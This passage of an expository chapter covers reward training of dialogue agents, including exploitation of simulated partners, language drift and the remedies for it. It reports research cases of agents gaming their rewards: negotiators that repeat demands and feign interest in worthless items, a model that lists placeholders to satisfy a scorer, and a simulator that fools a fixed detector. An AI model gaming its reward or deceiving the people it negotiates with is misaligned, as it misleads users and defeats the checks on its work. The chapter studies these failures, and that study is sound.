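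A smaller gain with people does not prove that the model exploited the simulator. People may give half an answer or change their minds, and a model that never practised with such customers may have learned real skills that don't help with them. The best test is to keep the tasks and the two checkpoints fixed and change only the partner.

### A negotiator trained against a frozen copy

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, tested an agent fine-tuned with reinforcement learning against both its training partner and people. They used the game in which two players negotiate in free text to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. At least one kind of item is worth something to both players, so in this version they can't both get the full 10 points. When one player declares a deal, each enters the division they think they agreed on, and both score nothing if the entries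 differ. They may also give up after ten turns.

The researchers collected 5,808 dialogues between pairs of online workers, who earned $0.15 per dialogue and another $0.05 for the maximum score. The pairs reached a deal in 80.1% of the dialogues, and the average score was 6.0.

In the supervised stage, a recurrent network learned to predict the words of both players and the final division. It wrote fluently but compromised too readily. In the reinforcement stage, it played 4,086 games against a frozen copy of itself. It learned by REINFORCE, with its own points as the reward and a running average as the baseline. Lewis and colleagues froze the copy because the language became less human when both sides learned. They also made one supervised update after every four reinforcement updates.

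Training multiplied the reward for an action by 0.95 for every word between that action and the end of the game. A typical human dialogue in the collection has 6.6 turns of 7.6 words, or about 50 words, so its first word would get less than 8% of the weight of its last. Training therefore acted mainly on the closing exchanges, where an agent decides whether to accept an offer or hold out.

### Better against the copy, worse against people

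Lewis and colleagues then tested the agents on new sets of items and values, both against the frozen supervised model and against people.

| | Supervised, against the frozen model | Reinforced, against the frozen model | Supervised, against people | Reinforced, against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average score | 5.4 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Opponent's average score | 5.5 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
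| Games that end in a deal | 87.9% | 89.9% | 76.5% | 67.3% |
| Agent's score per deal | 6.2 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Opponent's score per deal | 6.2 | 4.7 | 7.6 | 7.5 |

The agent gained 1.7 points against its training partner. The partner lost 1.3, so roughly three quarters of the gain came from the partner's share.

Against people, the fine-tuned agent averaged 0.4 points less than the supervised agent. It earned slightly more per deal but made fewer deals. If it had kept the supervised agent's deal rate, it would have averaged about 4.9. At its lower rate, it needed about 7.0 points per deal to match the supervised agent but earned 6.4. The people who played against it also scored less on average.

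Lewis and colleagues write in their introduction that agents trained with reinforcement learning outperform their supervised counterparts in negotiations with humans. For the agent that had this training but did not plan ahead, that is true only of the score per deal. This measure excludes games that ended without a deal, which makes a stubborn agent look better because the hardest negotiations are the most likely to fail. The claim better fits an agent that had no reinforcement learning, the supervised model that planned each message by simulating possible continuations, which averaged 5.2 against people.

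Lewis and colleagues don't report how many games people played. With 190 games per agent, the 9.2-point fall in the deal rate would be about twice its standard error, so the 0.4-point loss in average score could be partly chance. Even so, the 1.7-point gain did not appear in this test.

### Why people walked away

The agents trained or programmed to pursue points, including those that planned ahead, tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. This worked better on the frozen model than on people, who often chose to score nothing rather than give in to an opponent that would not compromise. The participants believed they were playing against other people, and few seemed to notice that they weren't, so distrust of machines cannot explain much of their refusal to give in.

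The way words were sampled from the frozen model may have made it especially likely to give in. Lewis and colleagues note that accepting an offer often has a higher likelihood than making a counter-offer, because there are fewer ways to agree. They also sampled words at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature $T$ controls how random the choice is. Each word's probability is raised to the power $1/T$, which at 0.5 means squaring it, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose people accept a certain offer 40% of the time, always with "Deal", and otherwise make a counter-offer that starts with one of six words, each 10% of the time. A model that reproduces these frequencies exactly before the temperature is applied will say "Deal" with probability $0.16 / (0.16 + 6 \times 0.01) = 0.73$. An agent that makes the same demand twice then gets its way 93% of the time, compared with 64% against people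 who keep playing.

Another habit looks even more like exploitation. The agent that combined reinforcement learning with planning often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated people. Lewis and colleagues suggest that such messages usually come at the end of human dialogues, when the other player rarely negotiates further. A model trained on those dialogues therefore predicts that the partner will accept whatever follows.

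Stubbornness sometimes worked with people too. In one game, the same agent asked for the hat and the book. The person refused and asked for the book, and the agent said "Ok" but repeated its demand. The person accepted the three balls, and the agent scored 10 to the person's 6. The goal-driven agents also learned to feign interest in worthless items, so not everything they learned was specific to the frozen model.

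The terms of the game may exaggerate how readily people leave. If the bonus in the test worked as it did during data collection, a worker who could no longer get the maximum score lost no money by leaving. Someone who needs a flight tomorrow has more reason to keep negotiating with a stubborn agent.

### Reading a dialogue and taking part in one

Having people read finished dialogues is cheaper than having them take part. Liu and colleagues had online workers read 100 conversations between each version of their cinema-ticket system and the simulated user. Three workers rated each system turn from 1 (frustrating) to 5 (the best way to help the user).

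| Version of the system | Average rating |
|---|---|
| supervised | 3.99 |
| supervised, then 1,000 dialogues with a teacher's corrections | 4.38 |
| the same, then reinforcement learning | 4.60 |

The teacher's corrections account for 0.39 of the rise from 3.99 to 4.60, and reinforcement learning accounts for the other 0.22. The workers did not rate a version trained with reinforcement learning but no corrections. The customer in these dialogues was still the partner the system had trained with. The workers only read the dialogues, so they could notice an irritating reply but could not hang up or misunderstand a question. Their ratings therefore provide little evidence of how the system would cope with people who do.

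Dialogues between the reinforced image-guessing models of Das and colleagues had helped human readers identify the image. In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017) had people question either the supervised or the reinforced answerer about an image they could not see, then try to pick it out of a pool. The reinforced answerer outperformed the supervised one with a machine questioner but not with people. One possible reason is that the machine questioner had adapted to the answerer during training, while the people had not.

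Results were more encouraging for a spoken dialogue system. In *Continuously Learning Neural Dialogue Management* (2016), Su and colleagues report that reinforcement learning after a supervised stage improved their system with both a simulated user and paid human subjects, especially when the input was noisy. The gains may have carried over to people because the trained network chose dialogue acts rather than words. It could learn when to ask for confirmation, which also helps when the system mishears a person, but it could not discover a phrase that happened to sway the simulator.

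### A simulated customer that is too predictable

Customers simulated by language models are far more varied than the frozen recurrent network, but agents can still exploit them. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two customer-service agents from the same 32-billion-parameter model, without a supervised first stage. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer for both, at a temperature of 0.1 for one agent and 1.0 for the other. At 0.1, two possible next words with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 shift to 0.98 and 0.02, so the customer reacts nearly the same way every time.

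The agent trained with the predictable customer earned more reward and learned faster than the one trained with the more random customer. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents on τ²-bench with two models as the customer. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the first agent's scores stayed high throughout training. With GPT-4.1, its retail score peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, even though its training reward stayed high. The second agent's scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and ended higher than the first agent's.

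The decline is hard to explain only by a lack of practice with GPT-4.1's style, because the agent had even less practice at step 300, when its score was still rising. Some of what it learned later must have helped with DeepSeek and hurt with GPT-4.1, although the curves do not identify the behaviour. No people took part, so the experiment shows partner exploitation between two simulators and does not show which agent customers would have preferred.

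A developer who had looked only at training reward would have chosen the worse agent. The same caution applies to Zeng and colleagues' main result, because DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing. After supervised training on about 3,000 dialogues, reinforcement learning raised their larger agent's success rate from 62.7% to 79.5%. They did use the higher temperature for that run. Supervised training on 20,000 dialogues reached 77.5% without reinforcement learning.

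### Assistants tested on 283 people

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They used GRPO to train several copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant that had already been through general instruction training, changing only the simulated user between copies. Two language models scored each conversation of up to five exchanges, and the average of their scores was the reward.

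All the simulated users came from one 14-billion-parameter model. In the simplest version, Suh and colleagues prompted the model to play a user with a certain aim. A second version began with a real user's first message, and a third added personas, such as an impatient user. For the fourth, the learned simulator, they fine-tuned the model on real users' messages from WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations.

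Each finished assistant was paired with every simulator, including another learned simulator that was not used to train any assistant. The table gives the judges' scores, from 0 to 100.

| User in the test | Before training | Trained with the simple role-player | Trained with the learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| role-player with a real first message | 63.3 | 82.9 | 87.5 |
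| role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 84.8 |
| learned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| second learned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the simple role-player gained 20 points with that role-player but only 12 with the learned simulators. The other assistant gained between 20 and 24 points with every user and slightly outscored the first assistant even with the simple role-player, which is what we would expect if it had learned a general skill.

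In a test with people, 283 participants each chose a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a language. They wrote with two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns and picked the better reply at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-player to the untrained one in 50.6% of comparisons (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so that training made no detectable difference. They preferred the assistant trained with the learned simulator to the untrained one in 58.1% (54.3% to 61.8%) and to the one trained with the role-player in 57.3%.

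Partner exploitation may not fully explain the failure of the role-player's assistant. It scored 12 points above the untrained model with simulators it had not trained with, yet people saw no difference. The same two judges scored all the simulated conversations, so some of the 12 points may reflect the judges' preferences. A test that changes the simulator but keeps the judges cannot detect this. On WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' conversations, a different panel of language models judged the replies. The role-player's assistant beat the untrained model in 55.4% of comparisons, and the learned simulator's assistant beat it in 68.4%.

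Both assistants scored lower in later turns of their conversations with the learned simulator, but the role-player's assistant declined faster, so the gap between them also widened. A supervised model declines in much the same way after its own mistakes lead it into situations unlike its training data. For this comparison, Suh and colleagues used the assistant trained with a real first message.

The implications for bookings and customer service are less clear. On WildBench, the choice of simulator mattered most for creative writing and made no significant difference for mathematics and coding, where a task tends to have a right answer. A booking also has a right answer, but the agent can find it only by talking to the customer. Suh and colleagues leave task-oriented tests such as τ-bench to future work.

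### An easier customer does not always mean a false gain

*MIMESIS* reports that a GPT-5.5 agent on τ-bench succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when leading commercial models played the customer, and 63.6% of the time with human customers. This gap is wider than the one Zhou and colleagues found, but their study has the same 63.6% figure. If *MIMESIS* took the figure from that study, and the agent there was an older model, then some of the gap is due to the stronger agent rather than easier customers.

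Both comparisons measure the level $J$ for a fixed agent, not the gain $G$. If a simulated customer raises the success rates of both the supervised and the reinforced model by 15 points, the rates are too high but the difference between them is right. A gain is misleading only when training changes how much the agent benefits from the simulator's peculiarities.

*Not Every User Says It All* offers a way to check this, though only with simulated customers. After the customer writes a reply, a program replaces each sentence with "[inaudible]" with a probability of 0.2 or 0.4. The customer's goal and behaviour stay the same, and only the agent receives less information. The researchers trained two small models with GRPO on complete replies, then tested them on both complete and partly inaudible ones. They used the retail part of τ²-bench and ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks for restaurants, hotels,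 trains and attractions. Each table cell gives success before and after reinforcement learning, which started from the original models without a supervised stage.

| Test and model size | Complete replies | 20% missing | 40% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, 4 billion parameters | 46.7 → 53.9 | 40.5 → 51.0 | 32.0 → 41.2 |
| Retail, 2 billion parameters | 41.2 → 40.2 | 33.0 → 36.6 | 30.7 → 33.3 |
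| Bookings, 4 billion parameters | 77.3 → 85.5 | 72.6 → 80.5 | 69.0 → 74.6 |
| Bookings, 2 billion parameters | 49.0 → 74.9 | 42.6 → 69.2 | 40.7 → 63.7 |

Every model succeeds less often when sentences are missing, but most of the gain remains. The larger model gained 7.2 points on retail tasks with complete replies and 9.2 with 40% of the sentences missing. On bookings, its gain shrank from 8.2 to 5.6 points. The retail figures come from only 34 tasks, so small differences mean little. Still, the agents seem to have learned something that also helps with less forthcoming customers, at least when a visible marker shows that a sentence is missing, which doesn't happen when people leave something out.

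### Practice with difficult or realistic customers

Under ordinary GRPO, training the agent on replies with missing sentences, to match the customers it would meet, did not help it serve those customers better than training on complete replies. The researchers tried fixed rates of missing sentences, mixtures and a rate that rose during training, but none produced a gain larger than the variation between runs. On retail tasks, the larger model trained with 40% of the sentences missing succeeded 39.2% of the time under those conditions, against 41.2% for the one trained on complete replies.

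Prompting the agents to ask more questions did not help either. A warning that replies might be incomplete made the booking agents ask roughly five times as often when a sentence was missing, but it changed success by less than two points in either direction. The researchers think the agent fails to identify which piece of information the task still needs.

The remedy changes how GRPO assigns credit. Before each action, the agent writes down what the task requires, what is missing and how it is getting the missing part. The training program compares turns from different attempts where the agent wrote equivalent notes, and rewards those that led to better results than the others. The 2-billion-parameter model went through a small supervised stage, then trained this way with 40% of the sentences missing. It completed 76.8% of bookings under those conditions, compared with 72.0% for ordinary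 GRPO. The new credit assignment also helped when the model trained on complete replies, which are unrealistically clear. With 40% of the sentences missing at test time, that model completed 72.9% of bookings, 9.2 points above ordinary GRPO trained on complete replies.

*MIMESIS* trains the simulated user as well as the agent. The simulator, a 9-billion-parameter model, was first trained on human conversations, including some in which users had recorded why they wrote each message. Reinforcement learning then taught it 13 habits of real users, such as changing the requirements midway or refusing to clarify. Agents trained with this simulator averaged 29.5 across eight environments, against 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. They also scored 1.5 to 4.6 points higher with each of nine simulated users that neither group had met. *MIMESIS* does not test the trained agents on people,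 and gains with unfamiliar simulators may not carry over. In Suh and colleagues' study, the assistant trained with a simple role-player also improved with unfamiliar simulators but looked less good with people.

Simulated users that sound more realistic can be less reliable in pursuing their assigned goal. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) counted a simulated conversation as valid if the user covered at least 80% of the goal, ended the conversation properly, avoided basic faults such as repetition and passed as human with at least one of three detectors. Only 14.1% of conversations were valid with the simulator that had produced the better assistant in Suh and colleagues' study. Missing part of the goal matters more for bookings than for essays, because if the simulated customer forgets to mention the second ticket, the database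 check gives the agent a reward of 0 for the customer's mistake.

Gul and colleagues' own simulator reached 46.2%. They trained it with reinforcement learning, partly on a reward for fooling a detector of artificial users. When the detector was fixed, the simulator exploited it, earning the maximum reward for naturalness within 75 steps by writing much longer messages and having shorter conversations. They solved this by retraining the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest output. The simulated customer used to train an agent could be updated in a similar way, but it would need fresh examples of how people respond to the new agent, whereas the detector had real conversations to learn from at every update.

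## Loss of ordinary language, and ways to prevent it

Reward training can change a model's language as well as its strategy. If the model's wording or word meanings move away from human language, the change is called language drift. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model in the picture-guessing game that shortens "is it a cat?" to "is cat?". The success rate can rise while this happens, so a developer who watches only the reward will not notice.

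### Lost grammar and changed meanings

A person can still guess what an ungrammatical question like "Is cat?" means. A change in a word's meaning is harder to detect because the sentence may still be fluent. Suppose a booking model starts using "evening" for afternoon showings, and its simulated customer learns to interpret the word the same way. Their bookings succeed, but a real customer would arrive hours late.

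*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) studied changes of meaning separately from loss of grammar. In its strategy game, an instructor network sends commands such as "attack with dragon" to an executor network, which controls the units. The instructor can choose only from the 500 commands human players gave most often, so its grammar cannot deteriorate. Both networks first learned from human games and then trained together with PPO on wins and losses. Their win rate against rule-based opponents rose from 30.3% to 65.7%.

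The meanings of the commands changed anyway. The executor sometimes produced spearmen when told to produce swordsmen. Spearmen are slightly stronger in this game, so the misreading helped it win. When the executor played with the original instructor, which still used the commands as people did, the pair won only 48.4% of games. Some of that drop must come from the original instructor's weaker strategy, since it had never been trained to win.

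Jacob and colleagues also prove that meanings can reverse completely in a much simpler game. The instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue", and the executor pushes a button. Let $p$ be the probability that the instructor sends the right command and $q$ the probability that the executor pushes the button named in the command. Two mistakes cancel, so the pair succeeds with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. Training therefore moves $p$ in proportion to $q - \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $q$ in proportion to $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$.

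If the executor starts at $q = 0.7$ and the instructor at $p = 0.2$, then $p$ rises, but $q$ falls faster. Whenever $p + q$ starts below 1, the instructor ends up always sending the wrong command and the executor always pushing the wrong button, and the pair earns the full reward.

Their remedy is to train one executor with several instructors, each playing a version of the game with different unit strengths, so that a misreading that helps in one version may lose games in another. An executor trained with three instructors won 60.7% of games with the original instructor, but it had played three times as many games as an ordinary executor trained on a single version. When an ordinary executor played the same total number of games, it won 59.2%. With four instructors that neither executor had trained with, the shared executor's win rate was 1.5 to 4.2 points higher.

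### Why the reward does not protect the wording

When the reward depends only on the booking, "tickets how many many" earns the same reward as "How many tickets do you need?" if the simulated customer answers both as readily. Training then shifts the model's preference between them at random, as with the two greetings in the booking example. Because far more strings of words are ungrammatical than grammatical, these random changes mostly move the model away from English. In the supervised stage, every recorded word moves the model back towards what people say, but nothing in the reinforcement stage does this.

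The reward can also favor particular wording. If repeating a content word makes the partner slightly more likely to interpret a message correctly, training reinforces the repetition. When the partner is also learning, it adapts to the odd wording, which then doesn't lower the reward. Developers often freeze the partner to prevent this, but a frozen partner may still accept sentences that no person would write.

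### An English message between French and German

Drift is hard to measure in ordinary dialogue because no single reply is the right one. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) solves this with a translation game. One network translates a French picture caption into English, and a second network translates that English into German. The first network learns by REINFORCE, and its reward is the log-probability that the second assigns to the correct German caption. The second network learns by supervised training from the English it receives.

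Both networks had already learned to translate by training on transcripts of talks. Neither receives the correct English captions in the second stage, but the researchers have them and can score the messages against them with BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 100. The game has only one message, but the sender is in the same position as a dialogue model that chooses words and gets one reward at the end.

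| Training in the second stage | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| none | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| receiver only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| both networks, task reward alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| with a picture term | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| with a language-model term (general text) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| with a language-model term (captions) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| with both terms (captions) | 26.24 | 27.86 |

Training with the task reward alone raised the German score by 8.2 points and lowered the English score by 14.8. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the sender wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table", but the receiver still produced the German word for "man". One trained model wrote "punk" for 15 of the 35 captions whose English version contains "child", although nothing in its training data connected the two words.

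Lee and colleagues limited each message to the length of the French caption. Without this cap, the damage would have looked worse, because training didn't reward the sender for stopping and it tended to repeat the same token.

Most of the gain in German did not require drift, since the score rose by 6.1 of the 8.2 points when only the receiver learned. The versions with extra terms in the reward produced better German and better English than the task reward alone, so drift in this game was an unnecessary side effect of training.

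### Replies that satisfied a scorer

Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, measured language drift in bookings and negotiation. (They are not the group of the same name that trained customer-service agents in 2026.)

In one experiment on MultiWOZ, a model generated the system's replies to recorded user turns, and a program computed each dialogue's success rate as the reward. Success rose from 61.0% to 79.1%, close to the human clerks' 82.3%, but BLEU fell from 18.9 to 1.4.

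The corpus replaces names, times and numbers with placeholders, and the scorer checks whether the replies contain the requested ones, so the model learned to list them. When a user gave a day and a time for a train journey, it replied that a train was leaving a place on a day, repeated the day, and then produced several train-number placeholders in a row. This is both metric gaming and language drift, because the score depends only on whether certain placeholders appear, and the words between them don't affect it.

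Perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per word, measures how well a model still predicts human replies. It rose from 3.98 to 17.11, which is roughly the difference between guessing each human word from four equally likely options and guessing it from 17.

In the game with books, hats and balls, the model's score against the simulated opponent rose from 3.75 to 7.61 points, while the number of distinct replies across all the test games fell from 109 to 5. The model had learned to repeat its demand for the hat and the ball until the opponent gave in. Such repetitive replies can all be grammatical, so a grammar check alone would miss the problem.

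### Supervised updates during reinforcement

The simplest remedy is to keep training on human text during reinforcement learning. A developer can alternate supervised and reinforcement updates, or add the supervised loss, weighted by $\alpha$, to the reinforcement loss. In both cases, training on human sentences moves the model's wording back toward ordinary language.

The negotiator still ended with five replies despite having one supervised update for every four reinforcement updates, the ratio that Lewis and colleagues used. This is probably because recorded dialogues train the model only for situations that occur in them. People seldom demand the same hat five times in a row, so the recordings have little influence on what the model says after the fourth demand. On MultiWOZ, Zhao and colleagues tried one supervised update for every 100 reinforcement updates. The replies became readable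 again, but the success rate levelled off at a lower value.

Lu and colleagues measured this trade-off in the translation game. They trained the sender with an approximate gradient passed back through the receiver rather than with REINFORCE. The sender's English deteriorated just as badly, so drift is not unique to policy gradients.

| Training in the second stage | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
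| none | 29.39 | 15.68 |
| task reward alone | 14.5 | 27.11 |
| with supervised loss, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 19.16 | 27.43 |
| with supervised loss, $\alpha = 1$ | 29.73 | 27.35 |
| with supervised loss, $\alpha = 5$ | 30.84 | 24.64 |
| seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.29 |

A weight of 1 preserved the English without making the German worse. Raising the weight to 5 improved the English by another point but lowered the German score by 2.7 points.

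These figures come from the best point in each training run. A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), reports that in longer runs the English suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps. This happened repeatedly, and a larger $\alpha$ only delayed it. At about the same point, the gradients of the two losses began to point in opposite directions. The researchers suspect that the human text, which came from talks, differed too much from the task's picture captions, but they do not know exactly how the conflict causes the collapse. A developer who uses this remedy therefore needs human text that suits the task, a well-chosen weight and regular checks on the language.

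### Rewards for fluency and for matching a picture

Another approach is to make the reward depend on the wording. Lee and colleagues added two terms to the sender's reward for a message $m$:

$$R = \log p_B(\text{German} \mid m) + \beta_{LM} \log p_{LM}(m) + \beta_G \log p_G(\text{picture} \mid m)$$

The first term is the task reward from the receiver. The second comes from a separate language model and is high when the message is probable English. The third comes from a network that scores how well a message matches a picture.

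The language-model term repaired the grammar but hardly improved the choice of content words. Lee and colleagues counted how often the sender used a word when the reference translation contained it. With a language model in the reward, the figure rose from 22% to 55% for "to" and from 36% to 84% for full stops, but only from 38% to 39% for nouns. This is expected, because the language model scores a fluent sentence about the wrong subject as highly as one about the right subject. The term also led the sender to add quotation marks, which are common in the language model's training text but rare in captions.

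The picture term did little by itself, because it could not restore the grammar. Combined with the language model, it raised the figure for nouns to 43%, and the researchers found no further cases like "punk". With a language model trained on general text, the picture term raised English BLEU from 21.63 to 23.65.

These methods need extra data. The language model needs training text close to the task, since one trained on captions preserved the English better than one trained on encyclopedia articles. The picture term needs an independent record of what each message is about. A booking system has no pictures, but a database entry might serve the same purpose.

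### Dialogue acts instead of words

The reward cannot spoil the model's wording if it can change only what the model decides to do. He, Chen and colleagues (2018) built a negotiator this way in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*. Hand-written rules turn each incoming message into a dialogue act such as "propose, price 150". A network chooses the next act, and a program finds a sentence with that act in the human dialogues and fills in the price. Reinforcement learning trains only the network, so every sentence still comes from a person.

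"Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues" (He et al., 2018) compared a model that chose dialogue acts, such as proposing a price, with one that chose words. Both models negotiated over second-hand goods and played a game in which two players divide books, hats and balls. After supervised training, each model practised in 5,000 conversations against a fixed partner, with its own profit as the reward. People then chatted with the models and rated, from 1 to 5, how much their partner had behaved like a reasonable human.

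| Negotiator | Second-hand goods: rating | Deals | Items game: rating | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| another person | 4.3 | 91% | 4.6 | 78% |
| words, supervised | 3.0 | 75% | 3.8 | 70% |
| words, reinforced | 1.7 | 31% | 1.7 | 33% |
| acts, supervised | 3.3 | 84% | 3.2 | 67% |
| acts, reinforced | 2.8 | 22% | 2.8 | 38% |
| acts, supervised, with hand-written rules | 3.6 | 75% | 4.2 | 72% |

The word-based model's three most frequent sentences made up 81.6% of its output about second-hand goods. Two other versions, trained with rewards for fair deals and for long conversations, produced only three different sentences. The act-based models kept much more of their ordinary language, and people rated them higher.

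But dialogue acts did not stop the model from exploiting its partner. When the act-based negotiator trained with reinforcement bargained with people over goods, it made a deal only 22% of the time. Like the agent of Lewis and colleagues, it had learned to repeat its demand because its practice partner often gave in after a few turns. An act-based buyer rewarded for long conversations asked three times, in varied and polite sentences, to buy a $60 fitness tracker for $36. The seller said $50 was the limit, but the buyer still submitted an offer of $36. Hand-written rules for compromise, such as splitting the difference on price, worked better with people than reinforcement did.

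This remedy also needs a designer to write the acts and the rules that recognise them. Zhao and colleagues had the model learn its own acts instead. In the supervised stage, one part of their network processes the conversation and selects ten codes with 20 possible values each, which allows about ten trillion combinations. Another part turns the codes into a sentence. Reinforcement learning changes only the part that selects the codes, so the part that writes sentences stays as it was after the supervised stage. Assigning credit is also easier, because the model makes one selection of codes per reply instead of one choice per word.

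On MultiWOZ, this model's success rate rose from 57.4% to 79.2%, as high as the word-based model's. Its BLEU score fell from 19.1 to 12.8, while the word-based model's fell to 1.4. In negotiation, its score rose from 2.65 to 7.27 points, slightly below the word-based model's 7.61, and the number of distinct replies it gave rose from 58 to 202.

The remaining drop in BLEU could have two causes. Reinforcement learning can select combinations of codes that the sentence-writing part was not trained on, which may lead it to write poor sentences. BLEU also falls if the model gives the user more information than the human clerk did, and Zhao and colleagues observe that the model learned to do this. Without ratings from people, we can't tell how much of the drop would bother users.

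### Seeded iterated learning

Lu and colleagues keep reward training and language learning in separate copies of the model. In each round of seeded iterated learning, they copy the current model, called the student, to make a teacher. The teacher trains on the task reward for 4,000 steps and then writes a set of messages. The student imitates these messages for only 200 steps, and the receiver adapts to the student for 300 steps.

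The idea comes from research on how languages pass from one generation to the next. A learner who hears only a small sample picks up regular patterns more easily than irregular ones. A student that imitates the teacher only briefly should therefore pick up what the teacher has learned about the task and the regular parts of its English, but few of its new quirks.

The results fit this explanation. After most rounds, the student wrote more probable English than the teacher it had imitated. When the researchers stopped the cycle and continued with ordinary reward training, the English immediately began to deteriorate. The method reached the highest German score in their comparison, 28.29, with the English score unchanged. It used no human text in the second stage.

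The student handles rare words poorly. For a caption about skiers in front of a lodge, it produced "the dataare are ahead of the datad". When 22 people compared translations alongside the French, they preferred the student's English to the original network's 60% of the time, but there were too few comparisons to rule out chance. The follow-up also found that the student predicted human translations less well than a model trained with a supervised loss. Adding that loss to the teacher's training prevented the late collapse and gave the best English score of the methods tested, but the resulting model still predicted human text less well than the one trained with the supervised loss alone. Lu and colleagues left multi-turn dialogues to future work.

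### The KL penalty

Language-model developers more often use a KL penalty. For one decision in a fixed situation, let $\pi_0(a)$ be the supervised probability of action $a$ and $r(a)$ its expected reward. The policy $\pi$ should maximise

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written $D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ determines how large the penalty is for moving away from the supervised model.

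To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \pi_0(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(a) = \beta \ln\bigl(\pi^*(a)/\pi_0(a)\bigr) + \beta \ln Z$. If we put this into $J_\beta$, the terms in $\pi_0$ cancel:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the supervised model's probabilities times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled to add up to 1.

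In the booking example, the supervised model asks for the date with probability 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Asking raises the probability of success by 0.5, so the optimal policy under the penalty multiplies these odds by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, they become about 4.1 to 1, a probability of 0.80. The last column gives the results for a supervised model that asks only 1% of the time.

| $\beta$ | Probability of asking, from 0.60 | Success rate, from 0.60 | Probability of asking, from 0.01 |
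|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 66% | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 70% | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 79.8% | 0.60 |

A strong penalty therefore also preserves the supervised model's bad habits. With $\beta = 0.5$, a model that hardly ever asks for the date should still hardly ever ask for it, even after perfect training.

The formula also shows why the penalty prevents aimless drift. For any two actions,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

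If two wordings earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as it was after the supervised stage. The penalty therefore keeps "How many tickets do you need?" more probable than "tickets how many many", which the task reward alone would not do.

The KL penalty preserves ordinary language less reliably when strange wording earns extra reward. Suppose a string of placeholders is a billion times less probable than an ordinary reply under the supervised model but raises the expected reward by 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the string's probability relative to the ordinary reply by only 7.4, so the string remains very rare. With $\beta = 0.01$, the factor is about 490 million, and the string becomes half as probable as the ordinary reply. With $\beta = 0.005$, the model would use the string almost every time.

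The penalty also does little to preserve variety. If a model always uses a sentence to which the supervised model gave a probability of 0.1, the divergence is only $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. And if the penalty applies only to the model that writes, a partner that is learning to interpret the messages can still change how it interprets the words.

Lu and colleagues tried a form of KL penalty in the translation game, and it did worse than no penalty. They attribute this mainly to the part of the penalty that rewards randomness in word choice, and results improved when they removed that part. Their reference model was a language model trained on English captions, not the supervised translator. Its input did not include the French sentence, so it could not distinguish a right translation from a wrong one. The result is therefore weak evidence against the usual penalty, whose reference model is given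 the same conversation as the policy.

Their analysis also connects the penalty to supervised updates. If we swap the two distributions and minimise $D(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, we get supervised training on text drawn from $\pi_0$. This penalises the model for neglecting things that people say, whereas the usual KL penalty discourages it from saying things that the supervised model would not.

### Whether more reward requires more drift

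Theorems in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) suggest that every remedy must have some drawback. They concern models that write out their reasoning $z$ before giving an answer $y$ to a question $x$. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the reasoning. Many language-model agents write similar private notes before each message to a customer. The customer has to understand the messages for the task to succeed, which limits how far the messages can drift from ordinary language, but nobody has to understand the notes.

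Sullivan and Koller define drift as the divergence $D(P \,\|\, \pi)$, averaged over questions, where $P$ is the distribution of what people would write. They prove three results:

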